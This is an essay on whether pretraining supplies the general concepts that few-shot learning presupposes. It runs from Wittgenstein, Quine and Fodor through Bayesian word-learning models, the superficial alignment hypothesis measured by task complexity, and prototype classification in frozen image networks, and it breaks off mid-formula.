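# Whether pretraining supplies the general concepts that learning from a few examples presupposes

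## What learning a word from examples takes for granted

Ostension is teaching a word's meaning by pointing at examples of what it applies to. Parents teach "dog" and "red" this way, and so do people who share no language. Philosophers of language have long doubted that ostension is the most basic way to teach a word, even though it seems to need no other words. Someone who points at an animal is also pointing at its colour, shape and material. Without some prior idea of which of these the teacher means, a learner can take the word in any number of ways.

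The same issue arises for current AI models, which can pick up a new category or task from a handful of examples. Developers rely partly on examples to teach them what counts as harmful or fair conduct. A model pretrained on a very large body of text or images may already have the concepts that such examples illustrate. If so, the examples only have to indicate which concept is meant, and what the model learns will depend on which concepts it already has.

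### Sepia, chess kings and rabbits

The best-known discussion of ostension, or teaching a word by pointing, is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). If a teacher points at something brownish and says "That is called 'sepia'", this helps a learner who already knows that the teacher is explaining a colour word. "Colour" is a general term, meaning a word or concept that applies to many things, and the learner can use it to work out what to attend to and what to ignore.

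A learner who lacks the general concept can misunderstand a lesson even when the teacher does everything right. Wittgenstein imagines someone defining "two" by pointing at two nuts. He calls the definition perfectly exact, but the learner may suppose that "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. The teacher could say "This number is called 'two'", but then the learner must already understand "number", and explaining that word with other words raises the same problem. Wittgenstein did not conclude that defining a word by pointing fails. He wrote that whether the word "number" is needed depends on the circumstances and the person, and that how the learner took the definition shows in how they go on to use "two".

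In Wittgenstein's chess example, someone can learn how to use a piece from the words "This is the king" only if "the place for it was already prepared". That person might know all the rules but never have seen a chess set, or might have picked up board games by watching, without ever putting a rule into words. Even a complete beginner can follow "This is the king; it can move like this", as long as he knows what a piece in a game is. The preparation can therefore be a skill that doesn't depend on a definition. Neural networks contain no written definitions, but a network could still meet Wittgenstein's condition through what it is able to do.

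Wittgenstein also considers the objection that the learner needs no language, only a correct guess about whether the teacher is pointing to the shape or the colour. He answers by asking what pointing to the colour consists in. People sometimes cover an object's outline with a hand when they mean the colour, or trace it with a finger when they mean the shape, but they don't always do so, and an onlooker who noticed these gestures could still understand the word differently. Part of the objection survives, because a lucky guess is enough for learning whether or not anything in the gesture guarantees it, and something about the learner then explains why the guess is "colour".

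The American philosopher W. V. Quine took the problem further in *Translation and Meaning*, the second chapter of his book *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language with no interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "Gavagai" might instead apply to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts, or it might name the scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. More pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and at rabbit parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but only after working out how the language expresses "same", and that translation is open to the same doubts. In practice, Quine wrote, the linguist assumes that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none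 for rabbit stages. The example is famous enough that a benchmark for AI models is named after it.

Quine's linguist already has a language. *Word and Object* argues that a child who has none must at least find some things more alike than others. Otherwise, after a dozen rewards for saying "red" in front of red things, the child would be no more inclined to say it for a thirteenth red thing than for a blue one. Quine called this prior sense of likeness a quality space. He described mapping it by rewarding "red" for crimson, discouraging it for yellow, and then seeing whether the child extends the word to pink or to orange. He also noticed that a child learning "ball" groups a red ball with a green ball and leaves out a red kerchief, while the same child learning "red" groups the red ball with the kerchief. A single measure of distance cannot produce both groupings, so the child needs likeness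 in different respects. This is another form of Wittgenstein's difficulty about shape and colour.

Quine (1969) returned to the subject in *Natural Kinds*, where he described an innate flair for sorting the world into kinds. In the central passage, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Natural kind*, he says that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, and that without "some such prior spacing of qualities" it could never form a habit. Quine held that this standard of similarity is in some sense innate. He saw no conflict with the view that knowledge comes from experience, because learning from experience needs such a standard in order to start.

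Nelson Goodman had meanwhile shown that the difficulty extends to all prediction. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two words fit this evidence equally well but lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because it has a long record of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none, so he relied on the learner's history rather than the examples.

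### Putting the prior into numbers

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, turned these observations into a model with quantities in it. Their learner has a hypothesis space, which is the set of all meanings it can consider when it sees examples. Each meaning h has a prior, p(h): how plausible the learner finds it before seeing any. The likelihood, p(X | h), is the probability of seeing the examples X if h were the right meaning. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the plausibility of h after the examples:

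p(h | X) = p(X | h) × p(h) / (the sum of the same product over all meanings)

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every meaning, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. A meaning with a prior of zero therefore has a posterior of zero, no matter which examples the learner sees or how many.

Xu and Tenenbaum calculate the likelihood by assuming that the examples are random draws from the things the word covers. If a meaning covers K things, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/K, and the chance of a particular series of n draws is 1/Kⁿ. A meaning that fails to cover one of the examples has a likelihood of zero. Among meanings that fit all the examples, those that cover fewer things have a higher likelihood, and their advantage multiplies with each example. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

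Suppose a learner is considering three meanings for the new word "fep", with the invented relative sizes and priors below. The learner sees one dalmatian, then a second and a third.

| Meaning | Relative size | Prior | After one dalmatian | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dalmatian | 1 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| dog | 10 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| animal | 100 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |

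For one example, the products are 0.1 × 1, 0.6 × 1/10 and 0.3 × 1/100, or 0.1, 0.06 and 0.003. Dividing each by their total, 0.163, gives the fourth column. The second and third dalmatians are evidence for the narrowest meaning because three dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if the word covered all dogs. They don't rule out the broader meanings, since every dalmatian is also a dog and an animal.

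Adults reason roughly like this. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students photographs of objects with made-up names and asked them to pick out other objects with the same name from a set of 24. On average across dogs, peppers and trucks, students who saw one example, such as a dalmatian, chose 76% of the other items at the middle level (here, other breeds of dog). After three nearly identical examples, they chose only 16%. After three different dogs, they chose 91% and still left out nearly all the other animals.

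In the table, the learner who has seen one dalmatian gives a poodle a probability of only 0.39 of being a fep, which is the sum of the figures for "dog" and "animal". To match the students' 76% with the same sizes, "dog" would need a prior about thirty times that of "dalmatian", rather than the table's six times. The sizes are invented, so the exact ratio means little, but people clearly come to the task strongly expecting a new noun to name something at the level of dogs or trucks.

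If the learner lacks the concept "dog", so that its prior is zero, but still has the other two meanings, then seeing a dalmatian, a poodle and a terrier will make it certain of the wrong one. The examples rule out "dalmatian", the whole posterior goes to "animal", and seeing more dogs will never change that. Even a tiny prior would prevent this. If "dog" starts at 0.001 and "animal" at 0.3, the same three examples raise "dog" to about 0.77. Within this model, examples can quickly make an implausible concept probable, but they cannot supply one the learner lacks. This is close to Jerry Fodor's argument that learning from examples can only select among concepts the learner already has.

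Xu and Tenenbaum consider a learner that gives the same prior probability to every possible set of objects. Its best hypothesis is always the smallest set that fits, which contains only the examples so far, so it never extends the word to anything new. To generalise, a learner needs a prior that puts most of its weight on relatively few meanings. Their prior gives zero probability to every meaning outside a tree of categories. This excludes meanings similar to grue, such as one that covers dogs first observed before next Monday and cats first observed later.

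Two features of the study limit the conclusions it can support. First, the size principle assumes that examples are sampled at random, and a teacher who uses her own three dalmatians as examples is not sampling at random from the world's dogs. Second, the measure of the students' prior knowledge was not fully independent of the learning it was meant to explain. Xu and Tenenbaum built the tree of categories from the students' own ratings of how similar the objects were. This is a sensible way to measure a prior separately, but the students gave the ratings after the word-learning task and were told to judge by whatever aspects had mattered to their choices.

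A teacher can also shift the learner's expectations on the spot. Xu and Tenenbaum recount a 1978 experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett in which an adult asked children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". One tray was blue and the other olive green. Many children worked out from one or two such requests that "chromium" was the colour, and roughly half remembered the pairing about five weeks later. Mentioning blue indicated that the new word named a colour, as "This colour is called" does in Wittgenstein's example. It worked because the children already knew that blue was a colour.

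### How weak the prior can be

A list of three meanings simplifies the arithmetic but is not very realistic. In *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014) reject the common inference in psychology that if any scene offers infinitely many candidate meanings, a learner must cut them down to a few before learning can begin. Psychologists often cite Quine for the claim that the candidates are infinite, but Blythe, Smith and Smith add that he never said this. They read him as worrying about meanings that always apply together, like "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts".

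Their learner hears a word on many occasions. On each one a set of possible meanings comes to mind, and the learner crosses off any meaning that is missing from the set. Blythe and colleagues assume that the true meaning always comes to mind and that every wrong one has some chance of not doing so. They then number the wrong meanings from the most plausible to the least, and let meaning number m come to mind with probability

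a(m) = c × m^(−γ)

where c is the probability for the most plausible rival and γ sets how quickly plausibility falls off down the list. They took c = 0.99 and γ = 0.01, which is a nearly flat ranking. The top rival comes to mind 99% of the time and the millionth still does so 86% of the time. In a simulation with about 16.8 million meanings, some 14 million would come to mind at every hearing. If the list is infinite, so is the average number.

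The learner still succeeds. A wrong meaning m survives t hearings with probability a(m)^t. The sum of these probabilities over the whole infinite list is finite once t exceeds 1/γ, here 100 hearings, and then shrinks towards zero as t grows. Eventually the top rival is the only serious obstacle left, so all but a fraction ε of learners have learned the word after about ln ε / ln c hearings. For 99% of learners, that is about 460 hearings.

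Blythe and colleagues also looked for the point at which a ranking becomes too weak for learning to succeed. If plausibility falls off only logarithmically, the learner can fail when the list of meanings is infinite, though in their example the failure would not show until the list passed 10¹⁸ meanings. Their first assumption, that the true meaning always comes to the learner's mind, turned out to be unnecessary. It can be absent on most occasions, as long as it comes up more often than any single rival and the learner keeps a tally instead of ruling meanings out permanently.

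So the learner needs only a ranking of meanings, not a short list, and the ranking can be very slight. This corrects the strongest claims about built-in constraints. It doesn't affect the argument about zero priors, because the true meaning is on the infinite list from the beginning. But a slight ranking requires many examples. With the ranking above and an infinite list, the chance of having learned the word within the first 100 hearings is zero, since the survival probabilities still add up to infinity. A child or model that learns a word from two or three examples must be using a much steeper ranking, so fast learning is evidence of a strong prior.

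The result doesn't answer Quine either. Blythe and colleagues agree that their learner cannot separate two meanings that always come to mind together unless one is more plausible beforehand. Their model also lets a meaning drop out because the learner failed to think of it, even if it fitted the scene. If "undetached rabbit parts" drops out that way, it does so because of the learner's habits of thought rather than any evidence from rabbits.

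### What a neural network might bring

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that control this arithmetic, and training adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors. The designers choose the architecture, which is the layout of the layers, before training.

Most current systems are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text or images from very large datasets, which produces a base model. A language model, for example, sees the beginning of a passage and learns to predict what comes next. Post-training, a later and smaller stage, turns the base model into an assistant and teaches it how to behave. During pretraining, a model that must predict how "The old photograph had faded to" continues will do better if it treats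 "sepia", "brown" and "grey" alike in some respect. It may in this way learn something that serves the same purpose as the general term "colour", without anyone defining the term for it.

If pretraining supplies these general concepts, they will lie in the model's representations. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input or a concept. Researchers can write this pattern as a long list of numbers and treat the list as a point in space, so that some inputs lie close together and others far apart. This is very nearly Quine's quality space, except that researchers can measure the distances directly, while Quine had to infer them from which colours a child called red.

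Few-shot learning means learning a category or a task from a handful of examples. Engineers can do it by adjusting a network's weights slightly, or by training a small classifier on top of its representations. In-context learning is few-shot learning in which the examples are in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, and the weights do not change. For example, a user might write three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word for the model to translate. Three word pairs are not enough to learn French from, so they must indicate which of the model's existing abilities the user wants. It is harder to say whether the same holds for less familiar tasks.

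A network has an inductive bias rather than an explicit prior for each possible meaning. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples. This bias can come from the architecture. For example, an image network that applies the same detectors across the whole picture will tend to treat a dog in the corner like a dog in the centre. The bias can also come from the training method or from earlier data. Xu and Tenenbaum say human priors may be innate or acquired, and the distinction carries over fairly well to networks, with architecture as innate and pretraining as acquired. Although pretraining is part of the model's learning history, it serves as background for learning from the few examples that come afterwards.

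A bias can also favour the wrong generalisation. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, connects Quine's rabbit with a well-known failure in image recognition, in which a classifier came to label snowy scenes as wolves because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. For Demichelis, the classifier is in the linguist's position, since nothing in the examples shows whether "wolf" means the animal or the snow. The comparison is limited, because a photograph of a wolf on grass would separate those two meanings, whereas no photograph separates rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. Without a photograph like the one of the wolf on grass, though, the training examples fit both meanings equally well, and the inductive bias determines which one the classifier learns. A person shown the same photographs would probably take "wolf" to mean the animal, having met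 many words for animals before and expecting another.

Whenever a model learns from a few examples, we can ask which general terms it brought to the task and where they came from. The second question is nearly impossible to answer for people, since nobody can raise a child without ever letting it see a dog and then test how it learns the word. Researchers can do the equivalent with AI models. They can train a network from scratch on the examples alone, leave chosen material out of pretraining, or search a network's representations for a concept before showing it the first example. If a pretrained model learns from the same few examples and an untrained model with the same architecture does not, pretraining supplied what the untrained model lacked. If both learn, the architecture and the examples were enough.

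## Whether examples can add a concept or only pick one

In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, a meaning with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever examples the learner sees. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a much broader claim, that nobody ever learns a new concept from examples. Few people have accepted it, but as Laurence and Margolis observe in *Radical Concept Nativism*, it has proved hard to say exactly what is wrong with his argument. If the argument is sound and applies to neural networks, examples can only pick out a concept that a pretrained model already has.

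### Fodor's argument

Fodor laid out the argument in a talk that appears in Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*. Learning a concept from examples means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and checking them against the examples. A learner can only check a hypothesis it can formulate, and formulating one takes concepts. To test whether "fep" applies to red things, for instance, the learner must already be able to think of things as red. So nobody can learn a primitive concept (one that isn't built from other concepts) by testing hypotheses. Fodor added that most concepts are primitive, and concluded that most are unlearned.

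*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) distinguishes three versions of this argument. Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) was mainly about expressive power, the full range of things a mind can think. A learner who has "unmarried" and "man" can combine them into "bachelor", and Fodor wavered over whether that counts as learning a concept. Either way, combining concepts never lets a learner express more than those concepts already could, just as no Python program can let Python express something new.

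In 1981 Fodor argued that nearly all ordinary words stand for primitive concepts. He reviewed attempts by philosophers, linguists and psychologists to define such words in simpler terms, and found that almost all had failed. It followed that the concept "carburetor" was innate, much as "red" might be. Experience could trigger such a concept without providing any evidence for it. He admitted at the end that he wasn't convinced.

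By 2008 Fodor no longer needed the claim about primitive concepts. Suppose a learner is testing whether a new word applies to things that are green or triangular. The learner must be able to think of things as green or triangular, and Fodor held that anyone who can think this already has the concept. On this view, even concepts with obvious parts can't be learned. He allowed that people might acquire concepts another way. They might learn a stereotype from examples, after which the brain settles on a nearby concept without reasoning.

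The 2008 version depends on what counts as having a concept. In his talk, Fodor complained that psychologists equate having a concept with being able to sort the things that fall under it from those that don't. He thought this was backwards, because people sort dogs from other animals by thinking about which ones are dogs. Wittgenstein's chess learner, whose preparation may be only a skill, fits the view that Fodor rejected. Most of the evidence about neural networks also relies on that view, because researchers mainly identify a network's concepts by testing what it can tell apart.

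One reply accepts that learning is hypothesis testing but argues that it isn't circular, because a learner can have the evidence for a concept before she has the complete concept. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, describe a dancer who has missed a class and learns a routine of eight moves by watching the others. Her first idea of the sequence is wrong, and she corrects it over several viewings until she notices that she has left out one move near the end. She is then sure of the sequence before she has put all of it together in her mind. The reply seems right for concepts with parts, but the dancer already knew all eight moves, so the example doesn't show how anyone could learn a primitive concept.

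Rule and Piantadosi think the argument applies to neural networks too, even though a network doesn't formulate hypotheses. The architecture fixes the number of weights, and each possible setting of the weights amounts to a hypothesis about how outputs depend on inputs. Training moves the network from one setting to another but never adds a setting. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, all of which exist before training starts. Any concept the model could acquire corresponds to some of these settings.

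In this sense pretraining, like learning from a few examples, adds no concepts to a network. But the same reasoning applies equally to a network with random weights and one trained on trillions of words, even though the two differ greatly in what they can learn from three examples.

### Can a learner acquire the general terms too?

The psychologist Susan Carey has argued that children do acquire new primitive concepts, and her main example is number. As Rule and Piantadosi recount it, children first learn the counting words as a list of symbols with almost no meaning. They match the first few words to the small sets of objects they can already represent, and then extend the pattern to the rest of the list. Through this process, which Carey calls bootstrapping, they gain concepts of larger numbers that they could not represent before.

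The philosopher Georges Rey replied that children must have been able to express these numbers all along, and that only the range of concepts they actually used had grown. Carey answered, reasonably, that if having a concept only means being able to develop it one day, then even the strongest opponents of innate ideas would agree that babies have every concept. But she doesn't specify in her own account which analogies a child can consider, and Fodor's question comes up again about those.

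Jean Mandler, a psychologist who spoke after Fodor at the same symposium, rejected the premise that learning is hypothesis testing because, in her view, newborns have no concepts in which to state a hypothesis. She thought they redescribe what they see in simpler terms, using about sixteen innate notions such as path, contact and container. On her account, the concept "animal" starts out as something that moves by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance, and "dog" comes months later. If she is right, children have some general concepts before the specific ones, which is the order that teaching by pointing requires, but they still need the innate notions to start learning.

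*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) shows how a learner could get general expectations from earlier examples. An overhypothesis, a term borrowed from Nelson Goodman, is abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers. In Goodman's example, someone draws a black marble from a new bag. One marble is normally weak evidence about the others in the bag, but if each earlier bag held marbles of only one colour, it is enough to suggest that the rest are black.

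A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a learner starts with two overhypotheses that it finds equally likely:

- **Uniform bags:** each bag is either all black or all white, with equal chances.
- **Mixed bags:** each marble is black or white at random, whichever bag it comes from.

The learner draws two marbles from each of five bags, and the two match every time. If bags are uniform, this was certain to happen. If they are mixed, each match had a probability of 1/2, and five in a row had a probability of 1/32. The odds are now 32 to 1 that bags are uniform. The learner then draws one black marble from a sixth bag. The probability that the next marble from this bag is also black is

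(32/33) × 1 + (1/33) × 1/2 ≈ 0.985

Without the first five bags, it would have been 0.75. The learner had learned from those bags how much it could conclude from a single marble, although they held no information about the colour of the sixth.

Kemp and colleagues replace the two options with a continuous scale of uniformity, and their model learns about individual bags and bags in general at the same time. They found that the best way to teach that bags are uniform with 64 marbles is to draw two from each of 32 bags. Drawing one from each of 64 bags shows nothing about uniformity, because there is no second marble from the same bag to compare it with. Drawing 32 from each of two bags shows a lot about those two but little about the rest.

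Something similar happens with children. Kemp and colleagues model an experiment in which Linda Smith and her colleagues taught 17-month-olds the names of four made-up categories over eight weeks. The two objects the children saw from each category had the same shape but differed in colour, texture and size. Afterwards, the children heard a name for a new object and had to choose which of three other objects shared that name. They chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a second experiment, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Children don't normally do this at 19 months. The model shows the same preference after training on the same eight objects, but it doesn't explain why children who had the same training without the names didn't extend the lesson to new categories.

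The model learned that shape, rather than colour or texture, determines what a name applies to, but it did not learn what shape is. Kemp and colleagues gave it separate lists of ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, and they acknowledge that this assumes the model can recognise a new shape as a shape. So the model had Wittgenstein's general terms from the start, and it learned from the training categories which one mattered for names.

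An extended version of the model goes further. From two categories of solid objects and two of substances, it infers that there are two kinds of category, one whose names depend on shape and one whose names depend on material. Kemp and colleagues did not give it the general terms "object" and "substance", but they did give it solidity, shape and material, the features from which it built them.

### What a learner can express and what it can reach

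Kemp and colleagues point out that "hypothesis space" can mean either every state of knowledge a learner could reach from any possible input or the hypotheses the learner is considering now. Fodor's argument is about the first sense, in which the space by definition cannot grow. The set of hypotheses under consideration can grow, and it matters much more to someone who has only three examples to give.

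Rule and Piantadosi develop this distinction into a reply to Fodor, starting with expressive power. A Turing-universal system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Some are extremely simple, such as a row of black and white squares with eight rules for updating them. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too, partly because people can learn such systems and reason about them. If so, a mind has no expressive power left to gain, and it makes no sense to require that learning provide more.

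Real minds have limited memory, however, and this changes what they can learn. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't directly learn a concept that needs six. If it first groups three of the symbols under one new name and the other three under another, the same concept needs only two symbols. Grouping therefore lets a limited mind learn more, even though an unlimited mind would gain nothing from it.

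Next they consider Fodor's claim that most concepts are primitive. They agree that attempts to define concepts in terms of other concepts have had little success, though they leave open how many concepts have such definitions. But even a concept without one could be made of simpler computations that are not concepts, as a letter in a computer file is made of bits that are not letters. This undermines the 1981 version of the argument but, they concede, not the 2008 version, which also applies to concepts with parts.

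Their answer to that version is that having a concept is a matter of degree. Let T(c) be the number of bits needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) the number of bits that a particular learner must still get from its surroundings in order to represent it. Then

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits. With an ordinary keyboard, the user has to supply essentially all of them. If the program also has 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter, the user only has to press them in the right order. There are 19! possible orders, so this takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, it takes about 52,000 bits. (They give 36,316, but that is the natural logarithm.) All three programs can produce the same texts,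 because they all have a keyboard, and they differ only in how much information the user must supply.

R(c) can even be larger than T(c) if the learner's existing beliefs interfere. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that relativity is an example for people who think of space and time as Newton did.

Fodor could object that this changes the subject, because having nearly all the information needed for a thought is not the same as having the thought. That may be a fair point about the word "concept", but what matters for learning from examples is how much information is missing. A handful of examples can supply 57 bits but not 587,000. Here, a pretrained model's *inventory* is the set of concepts it already represents well enough for a few examples to pick out, and *selection* is learning that picks out one of them. Whether a model learns something by selection then depends partly on how much information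 is missing.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A similar question came up among engineers who build AI assistants. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a pretrained language model on only 1,000 examples of good answers, and it became a strong instruction-following assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means adapting a model to follow users' instructions. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. On this hypothesis, post-training mostly selects from what the model has already learned.

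Critics tested this in different ways. Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Nathan Lambert (2025) reasoned that if pretraining had already supplied the abilities, performance should level off after a few examples, but on many tasks it kept improving with more training. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained only a model's final output layer. They found that this was not enough for good performance on reasoning tasks and concluded that such tasks need more than superficial knowledge.

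Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were disagreeing partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "abilities". Their alternative is to count bits. A task T consists of a range of inputs, such as school maths problems, and a rule for scoring the answers. They define its complexity at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that achieves at least that score on average:

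C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

C(T_δ | θ) = the same, when the program can use a model's weights θ for free

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The last quantity is the information that the model contains about the task. It has the same form as Rule and Piantadosi's degree of possession, with a task in place of a concept. The superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that many useful tasks have a large C(T_δ) and a small C(T_δ | θ). Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the score against the length of the program rather than setting a cutoff for "small".

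They look for short programs in three ways:

- **Prompts:** the program uses in-context learning, putting a few examples, and sometimes an explanation of the task, in front of each question.
- **Training data:** the program contains a set of examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- **Added weights:** the program contains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that someone has already trained for the task.

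The examples are compressed using the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well takes very few bits. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training data among medium-length ones, and added weights among the longest.

On their own, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths questions. A program of only 4,358 bits raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Most of those bits are the Python script, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits, or less than 200 bytes, for the examples. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph in an image dataset, raised the same model to 78.4%. Much longer programs did little better.

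These results explain how both sides could have been right. A few hundred bytes are enough for a large part of the performance, as the hypothesis suggests, but reaching the highest scores may take far more, as Raghavendra and Lambert found. Retraining only the output layer, as in Chen's test, produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so the failure of that test doesn't show that the information was missing from the rest of the model.

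### Untrained, pretrained and post-trained models

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared different stages of the same models. The best program they found for an untrained Olmo3 7B, with random weights, solved 1.1% of the maths problems, while the best for the pretrained version solved 67.6%. The two versions have the same architecture and the same possible settings of the weights, so Fodor's argument applies equally to both. Pretraining increased what a program could get out of the network without changing what the network could express.

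However, getting the best performance out of a pretrained model can take a long program. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, and one of 25 million bits to reach its best score at following simple instructions such as "use only lowercase". After post-training, a program of about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) worked almost as well as longer ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes what a model learned in pretraining much easier to access.

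Post-training for the Olmo3 models used about 180 gigabytes of data, far more than a few examples, and included training questions for both of these tests. Post-training also raised the maths score of a smaller model, SmolLM3, to 82.8%, whereas the best program for the pretrained version reached 58.4%. Some of that gain could be new ability rather than easier access to existing ability, and researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning in particular creates new abilities.

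All these lengths are upper bounds, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Researchers can only write programs that work and measure their length. A working program of 4,358 bits proves that the complexity is no higher than that, but a shorter one might exist. Low figures are therefore more informative than high ones, which may only mean that nobody has found a shorter program. SmolLM3, for example, reached its best pretrained maths score at 50 billion bits, about the size of all its weights, but the training data for that task is only about 30 million bits. In principle, a program that contained the data and repeated the training could reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

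Nobody has measured the complexity of these tasks without a model's weights either. It is presumably very high for maths problems written in English. The untrained network's failure is consistent with this, but a short program could exist even though none was found. So the amount of information the model contains about them, I(T_δ; θ), remains unknown.

A short program also doesn't always mean that a few examples would be enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program and ignore the work that went into finding it. A small adapter can result from training on hundreds of thousands of examples. Only the programs that contain their own examples show directly how much a model can learn from a few examples.

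A learner that has "green", "triangular" and "or" needs very little information to arrive at "green or triangular", even if it has never combined them before. Low complexity is therefore consistent with both selecting a concept from the inventory and assembling a new one. To tell these apart, researchers have to look inside the model before it sees the examples.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six pretrained language models and their post-trained versions using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to test whether a concept can be read from it. One concept was whether a statement is true, including statements with a "not" in them. The probes could read this almost perfectly from every model, even before post-training. Yet several of the pretrained models answered badly when asked, and post-training corrected them. That looks like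 selection, since the distinction was already present and the model learned to use it in its answers. But selection was only part of the explanation, because in the four models where Laubrock traced the change, the way the model represented the statement also contributed, strongly in one.

Laubrock also tested whether models could tell if a German text was written by a person or an AI. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data improved its answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, its answers became systematically wrong, with human messages looking more like AI ones and AI messages more like human ones. A probe trained only on news texts, using the model before fine-tuning, made the same mistake. The labels seem to have picked out a distinction that the pretrained model already made between news texts, and that distinction gave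 reversed answers for chat messages.

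## New object categories from a frozen image network

Image networks offer a fairly clean way to separate what a model already had from what the examples added. Researchers pretrain a network, freeze its weights, and then give it a few pictures of an unfamiliar category. Because the weights can't change, whatever makes the category easy to learn was in the network before it received the first picture, apart from a simple rule for using the pictures.

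Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, did this with ResNet50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories such as "bee" and "acorn". They tested it on 1,000 other categories absent from its training, including the coati, a ring-tailed mammal with a long nose, and the numbat, or banded anteater. ResNet50 represents each picture as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. To teach "coati", the researchers averaged the positions of a few coati pictures into a single point, the prototype. They did the same for numbats, then assigned each new picture to the nearer prototype. This rule is called prototype classification.

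With five pictures of each category, the rule chose correctly 98.6% of the time, averaged over all pairs of new categories. With one picture of each, it was correct 92.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same rule applied to an untrained ResNet50 reached only 56% with five pictures, which is worse than the 66% from a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels. Pretraining, rather than the architecture, therefore accounts for nearly all of the rule's advantage over guessing. Networks pretrained without category labels also did well. The more categories a network was trained on, the better it learned new ones.

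These accuracies slightly overstate the network's ability to learn new categories. Each test is a choice between two categories, and most random pairs are about as easy to tell apart as a gull and a pizza. The new categories also closely resemble some that the network was trained on. A network that has learned to recognise badgers has had to separate an animal from its pose, background and lighting, and the same separation works for coatis.

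ResNet50 had no output for coatis and nobody had given it the label, but its representations of coati pictures already formed a cluster that five examples could locate. That is all the definition of an inventory requires, so "coati" was already in the network's inventory. The inventory must also contain many clusters that no language has a word for. An inventory of this kind is a space rather than a list of concepts, and learning "coati" means finding out which region of that space the word covers.

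A new category's name can also locate its region. Sorscher and colleagues took word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from how words occur together in text, and looked for a rotation, shift and rescaling that would place the vectors for the 1,000 familiar category names near the matching pictures. They then applied the same transformation to the names of new categories, such as "coati", and used the results as prototypes. Accuracy was 93.4%, slightly higher than with one picture of each new category. Using two or more pictures can be more accurate than using the name.

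### Predicting the error from the shape of the clusters

Sorscher and colleagues also worked out why a few pictures are enough. They treat the pictures of a category as a cloud of points and predict the error from a few measurements of the clouds. Suppose the choice is between categories *a* and *b*, the new picture really shows *a*, and the learner has seen *m* pictures of each. The measurements are:

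- R_a², the squared radius of *a*: the average squared distance of its pictures from the centre of the cloud.
- S, the signal: the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a².
- D_a, the dimension of *a*: roughly, the number of directions in which its pictures vary. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's perpendicular axes, D_a = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …). Ten equal variances give a dimension of 10, and one variance that dwarfs the rest gives about 1.
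- O_a, the overlap of signal and noise: S times the share of *a*'s variation that lies along the line between the two centres. O_b is the same quantity for *b*.

Leaving out some smaller terms, the formula is

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(m·D_a) + O_b/m + O_a)

error = H(SNR)

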